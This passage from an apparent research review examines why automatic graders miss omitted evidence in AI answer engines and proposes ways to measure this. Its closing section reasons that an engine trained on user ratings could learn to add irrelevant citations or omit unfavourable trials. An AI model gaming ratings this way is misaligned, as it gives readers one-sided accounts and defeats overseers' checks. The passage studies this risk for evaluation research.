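The graders may have failed because a gap gives a language model no text to process. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could identify text removed from a document. The models performed poorly but improved substantially when placeholders marked the gaps. Someone grading an answer engine can't use this remedy, because they would need to know where the gaps were before inserting the placeholders.

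A low detection rate isn't always a failure, however. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), graders approved 78% to 99% of worked solutions from which the researchers had deleted a required step. The graders only had to decide whether the answer followed, so they could reasonably approve a solution if the rest of it implied the missing step. But a reader can't infer an omitted trial from the other trials.

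Fox and colleagues could not fix the problem by rewording the instructions or having graders vote. Listing the facts in the transcript first and then checking the note for each one did help, much as TREC's assessors do with answers. Even so, one version detected only 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A cheaper version detected 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

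The list is also easier to make for a consultation than for a web search, because one transcript contains everything the note could report. A grader of an answer engine could list facts from the retrieved pages, but the list would leave out any trial the search missed.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) detects omissions by replacing a fact in the source with a plausible alternative and measuring how much the probability of the existing summary changes. For example, if a source reports that a benefit lasted three months, changing "three" to "six" should make a summary that mentions three months much less likely. The probability of a summary that omits the duration should change less. This method distinguished included from omitted facts with an AUC of 0.825, compared with 0.640 for the best method that used only the text. It requires access to the model's probabilities, so a company could try it on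 its own engine more easily than an outside researcher could.

### What happens when ratings become a training signal

Wang and colleagues note that developers increasingly use automatic graders to choose the best of several outputs and to provide training signals. In their tests, graders were worse at picking out the original when it appeared with several faulty versions than when it appeared with only one. Miroyan and colleagues propose training models to imitate users' votes so that new engines can be tested automatically. They suggest adding objective measures such as factuality and agreement between claims and citations, but do not list evidence coverage among them.

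If raters favor visible citations but don't notice missing evidence, training an engine to earn higher ratings doesn't directly teach it to include that evidence. Suppose an answer cites trials A and B from the five-trial example, and the engine can add two more citations. Citing null trials C and D would raise coverage from 40% to 80%, while citing two irrelevant pages would leave it at 40%. If the Search Arena coefficients were causal, users would reward the two choices almost equally, so the engine would learn to add citations but not which ones the reader needed.

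This is an inference, because none of these studies trained an engine on such ratings and then measured its evidence coverage. The pressure to cover more evidence may also be weak rather than absent, since the expert users complained about missing viewpoints and the journalists in the EBU and BBC study marked answers down for missing context. A preference for longer answers could also increase coverage, though the extra length might go to more evidence for the same side.

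Researchers could test the most important step without training anything, by showing people pairs of answers to the same question, matched for length, style and number of citations. One answer would report trials on both sides, and the other would replace the unfavourable trials with more detail about the favourable ones. With 400 independent votes, an even split would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. A result near 50% would mean that training on such votes would do little to make an engine include the unfavourable trials. If people clearly preferred the one-sided answer, training on their votes could make an engine omit unfavourable trials more often.
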